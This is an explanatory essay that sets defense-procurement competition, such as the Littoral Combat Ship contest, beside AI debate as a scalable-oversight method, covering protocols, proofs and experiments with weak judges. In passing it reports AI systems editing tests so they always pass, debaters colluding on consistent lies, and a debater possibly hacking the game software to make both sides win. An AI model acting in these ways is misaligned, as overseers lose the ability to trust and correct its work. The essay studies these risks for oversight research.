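Rival contractors are least helpful in judging whether the buyer has asked for the right thing, because every bidder hopes to sell what the buyer has described, as with the M10 Booker tank. A firm with a different product might gain by objecting, but the requirement usually excludes it. Bidders may show that a requirement is impossible to meet, as with the Army's light truck, but they seldom show that the buyer has no need for something they could supply.

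A rival is more useful in choosing tests, because it will suggest any test that its own product would pass and the other firm's would fail. But it has no reason to suggest a test that both would fail. To find those tests, the buyer has to know how its forces will use the product.

Rival contractors help the buyer most with interpreting results, because each contractor's engineers can look for faults in the other's design. The buyer still needs people who can check whether the rivals' complaints are valid, much as it needs cost realism analysis to check a low bid.

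After the award, a rival gives the buyer an alternative, but the rival usually can't see the other firm's test records, as SpaceX couldn't see Starliner's. The buyer therefore needs its own inspectors to find out whether the winner is performing badly.

### Do competent buyers get better results?

The effect of a buyer's competence is hard to measure because good offices may get the hardest contracts, which could make them look worse than they are in a simple comparison. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2018), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, got around this by looking at deaths among certain types of employees in US federal agencies. A death can make an office less competent for reasons unrelated to its contracts, so if those contracts then go worse, the loss of competence is a likely cause.

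They combined records of individual contracts for services and works with data on each bureau's staff. More competent bureaus had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations, and the authors call these effects economically important. Cooperation within the office seemed to explain much of the result. *Buyer Quality and Procurement Outcomes* (Iossa, Decarolis and colleagues, 2016), an exploratory study from two years earlier, used a survey of federal employees and found that the quality of buying varied widely between agencies and changed little over time. Employees' views of how well their unit cooperated predicted results better than any other characteristic of the unit that the study measured.

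A death may also disrupt an office through grief or an unfilled post, so lost skill may not explain the whole effect. The study covers services and works, and a missile program may differ. It also doesn't test whether competition can make up for a weak office. But it gives some reason to think that the buyer's staff still matter once a contract is in place.

### What extra bidders did to small defense contracts

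If competition could replace the buyer's judgment, more bidders should generally improve the outcome. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) tested this in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, using about 86,000 contracts worth $10,000 to $40,000 each that the Army, Navy and Air Force awarded from fiscal 2015 to 2019.

Federal rules generally require officials to advertise a contract on a government website if they expect it to exceed $25,000. Officials advertised about 50 percent of contracts just above that line and 30 percent of those just below it. The two groups should otherwise be very similar, so if results jump at the line, advertising is probably the reason. The effect on prices was estimated separately, from how advertising shifted the whole distribution of prices.

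| Outcome | Effect of advertising the contract |
|---|---|
| Number of bids | About 60% more |
| Award price | About 6% lower |
| Chance of a cost overrun | About 7 percentage points higher |
| Chance of a delay | About 8 percentage points higher |

The price cut comes to about $1,500 on a $25,000 contract. The simplest estimates imply that advertising added overruns worth 5 or 6 percent of the award price, which would cancel most of the saving, but the margin of error on the overruns is wide.

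Results also depended on what the official was buying. A product's complexity was measured by how much small contracts for it usually overran. By this measure, fuel and lumber were simple, while medical services and housekeeping were complex. For the simplest quarter of purchases, advertising cut prices by 4 percent and caused no detectable rise in overruns. For the most complex quarter, it cut prices by 9.6 percent, but that quarter also accounted for the increase in overruns and delays.

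Advertising contracts does not seem to have made firms work less carefully. Among firms with several contracts, it raised the chance of an overrun by 7.6 percentage points, but comparing each firm only with itself reduced the effect to 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The increase therefore came mostly from which firms won. When officials did not advertise, they could invite firms they considered capable. Advertising required them to consider firms they didn't know and almost always to take the lowest acceptable price, which left them less room to use what they knew about suppliers.

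Carril and colleagues calculate that officials should advertise nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones, which would save about $104 million a year, or 1.5 percent. They also found that letting officials decide for themselves whether to advertise worked best for purchases of medium complexity, though it also lets officials favor their friends.

These contracts are very different from large weapons purchases. In a weapons purchase, the buyer can score quality and past performance, and it usually knows every bidder well, so it is less likely to hire an unqualified one. But a warship is much harder to specify than housekeeping.

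### The Littoral Combat Ship

The US Navy paid two teams to build rival versions of a small warship, then bought both in quantity before it knew much about how either would perform.

Admiral Vernon Clark, the head of the Navy, announced the Littoral Combat Ship in November 2001. It was to be a small, cheap and very fast ship that would operate near coasts with a core crew of about 40. Sailors would swap sets of equipment, called mission packages, so that the same ship could hunt submarines, clear mines or fight small boats. Work (2014), in *The Littoral Combat Ship*, acknowledges that Clark adopted the idea without the formal comparison of alternatives that normally comes before a new ship. Robert Work, who was an undersecretary of the Navy and supported the program, thinks that war games and studies from the 1990s gave Clark enough reason to go ahead. He also reports that the defense secretary's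 office had refused to back the Navy's new destroyer unless the Navy's plans included a small warship. Congress complained that the Navy had not defined the requirement, but funded the ship anyway.

In May 2004 the Navy hired two teams. Lockheed Martin's ship, the Freedom, had a single steel hull, while the Independence, from General Dynamics and the shipbuilder Austal, had three aluminum hulls. The ships also had different combat systems. The Navy had hoped to pay about $220 million per ship, but the first few cost more than twice that, and by the end of 2008 it had canceled five ships.

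O'Rourke (2011) describes the contest in *Navy Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) Program*, a report for Congress. In the summer of 2009 the teams bid for three more ships, and each team knew it would get at least one. Both bids were above the legal cost limit. In September the Navy announced that it would instead choose one design and give the winner ten ships. The new bids were much lower. The contracts the Navy eventually signed averaged about $440 million per ship, against a limit that inflation had raised to $538 million. The larger order must have helped lower the bids, but the threat of losing everything probably did too. The Navy didn't need to understand the teams' shipyards to learn that both could charge less.

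The Navy learned much less about the ships. When it announced the contest, the Freedom had been in service for less than a year and the Independence had not been delivered. O'Rourke notes the Navy could fairly reply that it had chosen other warships from paper designs alone. But these ships depended on small crews and interchangeable equipment, which the Navy had little experience with.

The rivalry did raise one useful question, but independent analysts had to answer it. Supporters of the General Dynamics ship complained that the Navy was giving too much weight to the purchase price and too little to fuel. Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama, where Austal was building that ship, asked the Congressional Budget Office to look into it. The office estimated that, in the most likely case, fuel would make up about 11 percent of the lifetime cost of Lockheed's ship and the purchase more than half.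 That made the Navy's emphasis on price look more reasonable.

On November 3, 2010, when the Navy was expected to choose one design, it instead asked Congress for permission to buy ten ships of each. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the two offers had similar prices and that Navy leaders could not settle on one. According to Work, Navy Secretary Ray Mabus asked his senior officers, "Do we want this ship to survive?" When they said yes, he proposed buying both. Work recalled that Mabus expected this to win over the congressional delegations from both shipyards' states. Buying both also avoided a protest from the losing bidder, which one senior Navy source had called a certainty.

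Congress had less than two months to decide, and the official estimates disagreed about which plan was cheaper:

| Cost of ships through 2015 | One design, 19 ships | Two designs, 20 ships |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | $10.4 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Congressional Budget Office | $11.1 billion | $11.8 billion |

The Navy said its figures were better because it had seen the actual bids, which it was keeping confidential. Competition had therefore given the Navy price information that the people who had to approve the purchase did not have. The Navy also expected that having two designs would add $842 million to the cost of owning the fleet, but it based this estimate on data from other types of ship because it had so little experience with these.

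GAO pointed out that a second design would protect the Navy if one proved faulty. O'Rourke persuasively replies that this protection was worth very little unless the risk of a faulty design was substantial, in which case the Navy should not have been ordering ships in quantity.

Congress agreed to the plan, and the Navy signed both contracts on December 29. By March 2011, the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) Program* (2011) listed cracks in the Freedom's hull as an issue for Congress. *Off Course*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes Navy records describing Lockheed's ship as "inherently directionally unstable". Navy tests had found this instability before Congress approved buying from both contractors.

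Worse breakdowns followed. In December 2015, three weeks into the first voyage of the Milwaukee, a new ship of the Freedom type, a software failure wrecked the gear that joined its diesel engines to its gas turbines. The following summer the Freedom took part in an exercise with one engine out of action, and seawater corroded that engine so badly that repairs took two years. Five of the ships broke down within ten months.

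The Navy could not easily maintain the ships itself. According to Defense News' *Cannibalized parts, systems that sailors can't fix* (2021), only the original manufacturers knew how to repair some systems, and flying contractors overseas for routine maintenance could cost more than $1 million. GAO (2021) found much unplanned repair work, often because the Navy had not understood a ship's condition before planning the job. Having a second shipbuilder helped little, since the two types of ship could not share parts or crews.

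### How far the shared requirement was to blame

Both ships had serious faults, which makes it tempting to blame the requirement for everything. Sorting the faults by ship gives a more mixed answer:

| Problem | Ships affected | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked hull, poor steering | Freedom | Lockheed's design or construction |
| Broken combining gear | Freedom type | A software failure, in machinery needed for top speed |
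| Corroded waterjet tunnels | Independence | General Dynamics' design |
| Excess weight | Both | Construction began before the drawings were complete |
| Limited ability to survive damage | Both | The requirement for a small, fast ship |
| Dependence on contractors for repairs | Both | The requirement for a small crew |
| Late or ineffective mission packages | Both | The Navy's choice of equipment |

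The requirement does not explain the corrosion or the steering faults. A longer trial of both ships could have shown the Navy which faults were specific to one design, so that it could choose the other ship or demand repairs. The Navy lost much of this benefit by ordering 20 ships so early.

The demand for speed did more damage. The Navy wanted more than 40 knots, and according to ProPublica both teams started partly from the designs of fast ferries. A ship that goes that fast soon runs out of fuel, and heavy protection would slow it down. Yet the Congressional Budget Office, in one of its cases, assumed that the ship would travel at 30 knots or more only about 3 percent of the time, based partly on how the Navy had used the Freedom during a year of service. The Navy said that both designs met its main requirements, so comparing them could not show that the speed was not worth the limits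 it put on range and protection.

The mission packages were an even bigger gap, because neither team's ship could do its main jobs without them. O'Rourke reports that four of six missiles missed their targets in a test, and that the ship would have had to stop to deploy its first set of submarine-hunting equipment. A contest between two hulls could not reveal either problem. *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), reports that the Navy began operational testing of the mine-clearing package in August 2022. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022) found that the fleet had still not shown it could perform its missions.

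So the Navy's own decisions about speed, crew size and equipment probably explain most of why the ships were not useful, while the two designs account for many of the breakdowns. Work would dispute the first point. He argued that the ship made sense as part of a larger network of warships, and that the Navy was getting "very nearly the exact ship it asked for". The quoted claim is a fair defense of the shipbuilders, but it also shows how much the ship's usefulness depended on what the Navy had asked for.

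ProPublica reports that the Navy's shipbuilding experts doubted the concept from the start, and that a former admiral who worked on the plans regretted not objecting more forcefully. As with the F100 engine, the buyer had some of the knowledge it needed but did not act on it.

The contracts let the Navy stop ordering ships, without penalty, if a builder performed badly. But each of the two shipyards had its own group of politicians who wanted to protect its jobs, and when the Navy said 32 ships were enough, Congress made it buy three more. NASA's attachment to having two crew capsules had a similar effect, though that pressure came largely from inside the agency.

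### Enough sellers, with different weaknesses

Even a knowledgeable buyer needs firms that can compete. The number of American aerospace and defense prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with the Pentagon on large weapons, has fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s, according to a Pentagon report that OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National* (2022) summarizes. Three sources now supply 90 percent of missiles.

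People often trace the mergers to the "Last Supper", a 1993 dinner at which Pentagon leaders told defense executives that there would not be enough work for all their firms. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) argues that this story gives one policy too much of the blame and leaves out other trends that mattered at least as much. It also raises the concern that the story encourages reforms that would further weaken the government's ability to manage its purchases.

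As defense contractors merged, the five largest increased their share of Pentagon contract dollars from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000, according to NBER's *DoD Contractor Mergers Upped Use of No-Bid, Cost-Plus Deals* (2018). Carril and Duggan (2018), in *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, found that this concentration led the government to award more money without competition or after a single bid, and to use more cost-plus contracts. But they found no evidence of a significant rise in the cost of large weapons. They infer that the government, often the only customer, was powerful enough to hold prices down.

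This is good news about bargaining, but it provides little evidence about the buyer's information. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer has to judge whether the firm's spending was reasonable, and a merger leaves the buyer with fewer firms to compare. Consolidation therefore increases the buyer's need for expertise even if prices stay the same.

The firms also have to actually compete. Collusion would spoil a contest, but firms can reach a similar result without communicating. Harrison (2012), in *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions*, modeled an order for 100 units in which each firm knows the other's costs and bids in secret. Buying from a single supplier would cost the government $46,372 to $50,809, depending on the supplier's profit. If the government instead splits the order 60–40 between two firms in a single round, it pays at least $59,005. Part of the increase comes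 from paying for development twice and from slower learning, but both firms also have good reason to bid high. A buyer that sees two high bids can't tell from the bids alone whether the firms colluded, the job is expensive, or the contest was badly designed.

Harrison found that a better-designed competition can reduce the cost. In one version, the government splits only the first few units between firms and then gives the rest to one firm. This saves at most 3 percent compared with buying from the most expensive single supplier, or 7 percent if the order is for 1,000 units. If development costs twice as much and the first unit half as much, the competition costs 8 percent more even at best. The government therefore needs a fair idea of the firms' costs and rates of learning before it can tell whether a competition will save money.

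Even honest firms can overlook the same fault. If two firms each have a 20 percent chance of missing a fault and work independently, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time. If both rely on the same supplier's faulty test data, they may both miss it nearly 20 percent of the time, and their agreement will falsely reassure the buyer. The Littoral Combat Ship teams built very different hulls, but they shared the Navy's assumptions about crews and mission packages. A buyer that wants independent opinions has to ask what the rivals have in common as well as how their products differ.

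### The case that competition saves expertise

Defenders of competition can reply that the buyer doesn't need to know this much, because choosing between two working products takes less knowledge than supervising the development of one. A person can drive two cars and buy the one he prefers without knowing how to design an engine, whereas supervising a single carmaker would require him to understand its drawings and accounts. On this view, a government short of experts should run more competitions.

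Competition can reduce how much the buyer needs to know. The Air Force ran its prototype contests of the 1970s with very small staffs, and competition later reduced the monitoring that its engine programs needed. Advertising for bids lowered the price of simple goods without detectable harm to performance. The Navy got much lower bids for its ships by threatening to drop one team, which was easier than working out what each shipyard ought to charge. Even an expert buyer might have taken years to negotiate a sole supplier down that far.

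The argument for competition is strongest when the buyer can judge what matters before paying. A car buyer can judge the seats and acceleration in an afternoon, but relies on other owners and on magazines with expert testers to judge reliability. A government buying a new weapon has no earlier owners to ask. In the engine contest, the Air Force's propulsion office supplied much of the expertise that a car buyer gets from others.

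Running a contest can also take more staff than supervising one firm, as the Navy found when it had to review two versions of a missile warning system. A buyer can avoid this by leaving the firms alone until they have finished, but then it has to judge the finished products. Naval officers could have sailed the Freedom and the Independence side by side to see which handled better, but they couldn't have compared how well the ships cleared mines, because the equipment for that didn't work yet.

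## How debate between AI systems is meant to work

A company that trains an AI system has much the same problem as a government buying a warship. AI systems now write large programs and do original mathematics, and the people who train them cannot check all of this work. During training, the developer rewards the system for work that passes some check, which makes the system more likely to produce such work. If the check is poor, the system may learn to pass it without doing the job. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that systems in training to write software often edit the tests to make them always pass.

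Three researchers at OpenAI suggested using a second AI system to expose the faults in the first one's work. The game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei described in *AI safety via debate* (2018) has five steps:

1. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
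4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so only one side can win the prize.

The developer trains both debaters to win. They can be two copies of the same model, which improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the first answer, on the theory that a system trained against a good critic has learned to give answers it can defend.

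Unlike lawyers in court, the debaters choose which side to argue. A debater can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points, so the debate can follow a single line of argument and stay short.

The scheme depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in a particular setting.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a debate could narrow to a single fact. Alice submits a large change to a program. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the value by tracing the function step by step. Bob disputes one step, saying that the software library it calls does not behave as Alice claims. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company's servers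 run a different version from the documented one. The judge can now look up the version number without reading the rest of the program.

If Bob turns out to be wrong, the judge has checked only one small fact. The judge can infer that the whole change is sound only if Bob was a capable critic who chose his best objection.

### What a weak judge can decide

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or cube. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Some of these questions seem to need so many steps that no real computer could finish answering them.

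In plain words, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle enormously difficult questions by watching two perfect debaters. The exact claim is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. In symbols, the answer to question q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

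Here x₀ and x₂ are statements by Alice, x₁ is a statement by Bob, and H is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning yes. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, and the judge ends up saying yes. Without debaters, the same judge could answer only questions in P, which can be solved in polynomial time. A single adviser who supplies a proof would let the judge answer questions in NP, whose proofs can be checked in polynomial time.

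Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are really 25. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, so at least one half must also be wrong. Bob points to it, and Alice has to split that half in turn:

| Range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
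| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 91 is prime. The judge notices that 91 is 7 times 13, so Bob wins. For numbers up to a billion billion, about 60 such splits would be enough.

The judge may not need to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculation made of simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob gives the location of one that is wrong. If there are about a billion steps, the location takes 30 binary digits. The judge reads those, then the result of that step and its two inputs, for a total of 33 digits.

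Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob had to know which half of each range Alice had miscounted.

### What the judge must still be able to do

In the prime-number example, the judge has to add and compare Alice's numbers, and test one number. More generally, the judge must assess the debate's final statement correctly and hold the debaters to what they said earlier.

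Judging the last step of a debate can be hard even when the step is small. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake. The dispute narrows to a single inference about "free functors", a term the judge has never heard. The judge may still be able to see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this, and wonder whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

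People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If the judge holds a false belief that no argument is likely to change, both debaters do best by going along with it. The two bidders for the Army's light tank went along with the Army's requirement in much the same way.

The formal guarantees mostly don't account for such weaknesses. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that they treat the checker as an efficient algorithm, whereas a person may make mistakes when checking. A few wrong verdicts can do a lot of damage in training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) compare debate with ordinary learning from labeled examples, where a good learner's error rate settles near the rate of wrong labels. They constructed debate problems in which every learner makes many mistakes for each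 wrong verdict. These are worst cases, and wrong verdicts may do less damage in real debates.

### False arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter a lot. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. They chose judges who reasoned well but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would need the debaters' help.

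The dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers made rules to stop most of them. For example, a debater could say something vague and decide later what it had meant. With AI debaters, the solution is to save a copy of the system when it makes the statement and let the opponent question that copy afterward.

Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims must be false: the first if A is false, or the second if A is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Bob knows that one claim is false, but he can't tell which unless he can work out whether A is true. Alice can then defend each claim in the same way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one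 of which is false, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it true.

For example, a quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, even when nobody can find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some point and none above it. Bob knows that she is wrong about one of the two ranges, but he can't say which without doing a calculation so hard that encryption relies on its difficulty.

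The judge can't reject all long arguments of this kind, because honest ones can look the same. A correct argument may also have a thousand steps that all have to be right, and a dishonest Bob can say there must be a mistake somewhere. For every physics question they had been studying, Barnes and Christiano could construct a false argument that they couldn't tell from an honest one.

They concluded that if the debaters can do only polynomial amounts of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is thought to be much smaller than PSPACE. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full and for the judge to check, with some help from random choices. Experts are often justifiably confident, from experience, of things they could never prove to a layman in this way.

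### Doubly-efficient debate

One answer is to make Alice write out the complete reasoning behind her answer in steps that a person could check, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes. Bob looks for a bad step and points to it. The honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the reasoning is, so a person could help to check a long legal contract by reading a few sentences.

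Their paper also explains why a rival is useful. Computer scientists already knew how a weak checker could verify a claim by questioning one powerful but untrustworthy system. Those methods need an exact mathematical definition of the task. Human judgment has no such definition, since a developer can ask people what they think of a sentence but can't write down the rule they use. The general theorems behind the methods fail when a calculation depends on a "black box" like this, but competition between two systems can make up for much of the loss.

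The drawback is that Alice must be able to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can check may be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own calculation is short. The developer would have to give up the narrowing that made debate attractive.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol brings back the narrowing but changes Bob's job. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. At the end, human judgment settles a claim small enough to check. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate was, provided she named the direction correctly.

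Suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten, and neither side can find it. Bob gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by ten percentage points. If she repeats the trick on that claim, he will be off by only about one point in the next round. Alice therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

But Bob could treat an honest argument the same way. If a true conclusion needs ten true steps and Bob gives each a 90 percent chance independently, the whole argument seems to have only a 35 percent chance of being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to find an argument that is "stable":

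chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one of the smaller claims is wrong, and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to these errors. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most do, ρ is 4. A 5 percent chance of error in each study then gives at most a 20 percent chance that the conclusion is wrong. For an argument with ten essential steps, ρ is 10.

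False arguments lose on average whether or not they are stable. True arguments can also lose if they are unstable, so the method gives up some correct answers for safety. Alice must also be able to answer the smaller claims she relies on. The computing that the proof allows Bob grows steeply with the number of claims per round. The factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee is therefore much more practical when Alice splits her argument into only a few parts at a time.

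An early version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability did not support the proof. Three of the authors found the error, and a version dated July 2026 corrects it.

### Arguments that can survive a few errors

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Bob may now object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses. Otherwise he picks one of her smaller claims at random, with odds that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each.

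Suppose the question is whether most of 99 papers are sound and support a certain method. If the true answer is no, at most 49 of them do, so any larger number that Alice names must include some false claims:

| Papers Alice counts as support | Least number that must be false | Chance of finding one in a random check |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 60 | 11 | 18% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |

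Bob can catch Alice fairly easily if she claims 66 papers. If she claims 50, he might have to check all of them, so the rules let him reject her argument as too sensitive, even if it is true.

When the debate has several levels, the chances multiply. With a one-in-four chance at each of five levels, Bob catches a false answer about once in 1,024 debates, so he needs about 3,100 debates to have a 95 percent chance of catching one. By comparison, checking every claim in a five-level argument with 99 parts at each level would take more than nine billion checks.

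Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better.

Bob's part is almost mechanical, which raises the question of whether a rival is needed. Chen, Kalai and Xi show in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that a weak checker can sometimes verify a single AI system's work with spot checks. Their main condition is similar: the result must stay the same if a small share of the human judgments behind it are wrong. But their method requires a calculation fixed in advance, whereas a debater can break down the problem as the debate proceeds.

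### How debaters differ from contractors

Debate between AI systems is more like a bid protest than a fly-off. In a fly-off, a fighter completes its mission or runs out of fuel, whatever its maker claims. Debates and protests produce arguments, which have no effect until someone judges them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a lying system can win by being more convincing than a truthful one.

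Some debates end in something like a flight test. The judge can run a program, or count the score in a game of Go between players far stronger than himself. But if the question is whether a ten-year plan is safe, the judge can't wait ten years to name the winner. GAO's lawyers can compare a written record with fixed rules. A judge of debates needs some equivalent, but for many questions nobody has written the rules.

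Debaters can know more about each other than rival contractors can. SpaceX had no access to Boeing's test data, but two debaters can work from the same documents, and Irving and colleagues suggest letting each one see the other's earlier internal calculations. They think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

In the original theory, the debaters reason better than the judge but know nothing the judge couldn't in principle work out. This matters because debate can't settle a fact that only the debaters know. If only they have seen how a coin landed, one will say heads and the other tails, and the judge learns nothing. Lechner and colleagues argue that an AI system's advantage over people probably lies less in computing power than in facts it has learned about the world. If they are right, debaters are more like contractors than the theory assumes,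 and the judge, like the buyer, needs a way to check facts.

Using two copies of one model keeps the sides evenly matched, which is necessary because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob could not refute. But the two copies were trained on the same data and are likely to share the same mistakes. If both misclassify a piece of unsafe code as safe, neither will object to it. Rival firms can also share a bad supplier, but they employ different engineers, which makes shared mistakes less likely.

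The copies may also cooperate against the judge more easily than two firms would. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but decided against it because the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. They also worried that a very capable debater might break into the software that runs the game and make both sides win forever. They hoped the other debater would report the attempt in order to win, but it has less reason to do so if the attempt would make it win too.

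Even in theory, opposed debaters sometimes do worse than cooperating ones. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that two opposed debaters can never learn to solve, but that two cooperating debaters learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes. But cooperation requires debaters that act in good faith, and a developer who could count on that would have much less need for debate.

A developer has more control over the prize than a government does. Unlike the Air Force with its engine makers or NASA with Boeing, it doesn't have to keep the loser in business. The developer can also hold thousands of debates, with a model trained to imitate human judges deciding most of them. It can include questions whose answers it already knows to measure how often the honest side wins.

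## What experiments with AI debate have found

Researchers test debate on questions whose answers they already know, so they can count how often the judge is right. In the standard design, they assign opposite answers to two copies of a strong model, which then argue for their answers, usually for two or three rounds. The judge is a weaker model or a non-expert person.

The researchers then compare this result with two others. In one, the judge answers alone. In the other, called consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, and the judge can often question it. They normally have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

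Consultancy is fairly easy for debate to beat. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that beating it may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. They also warn that the judge's accuracy can mislead. Current models mostly argue for the right answer if they can choose, so a judge who believed everything they said would score very well while providing no oversight.

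### Debates about hidden texts

The early successes came from reading tests. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation that really appeared in it. The judges were right this often:

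| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge was too easy for a consultant to exploit, because it believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time. A later study led by Samuel Arnesen, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained a better-calibrated judge and still found that stronger debaters made it more accurate.

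These judges knew less than the debaters because they lacked a text, but judges can also know less for other reasons. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Debate also beat the judge answering alone when the text was hidden, but results on the other tasks were mixed. On the hidden-text tasks, judges did better than with debate when the researchers let them read the article.

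### Three successes in five pairings

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reported clearer gains on tasks with no hidden information. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. One model proposed a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then decided whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

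Plain accuracy would have favored judges that approve nearly everything, so the researchers used a score called macro-F1. They calculated the following figure once for correct solutions and once for incorrect ones, then averaged the two:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 70 percent. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions but zero for incorrect ones, because it never catches any, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.41.

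The table gives debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two columns show how often the judge had checked the solution for itself, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

| Task | Debater and judge | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate | Checked under consultancy | Checked under debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
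| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero. In those pairings the critic was little or no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. They summarized its objection when they could have tested it.

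In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at finding errors, and the judge kept checking. A critic might supply an input that made the program fail, or point out a grid that broke the proposed rule. Judges then approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A second consultant on the programming problems did not produce the same benefit, so the extra computing probably does not explain the improvement.

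Dropping the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time as judges who saw the whole debate.

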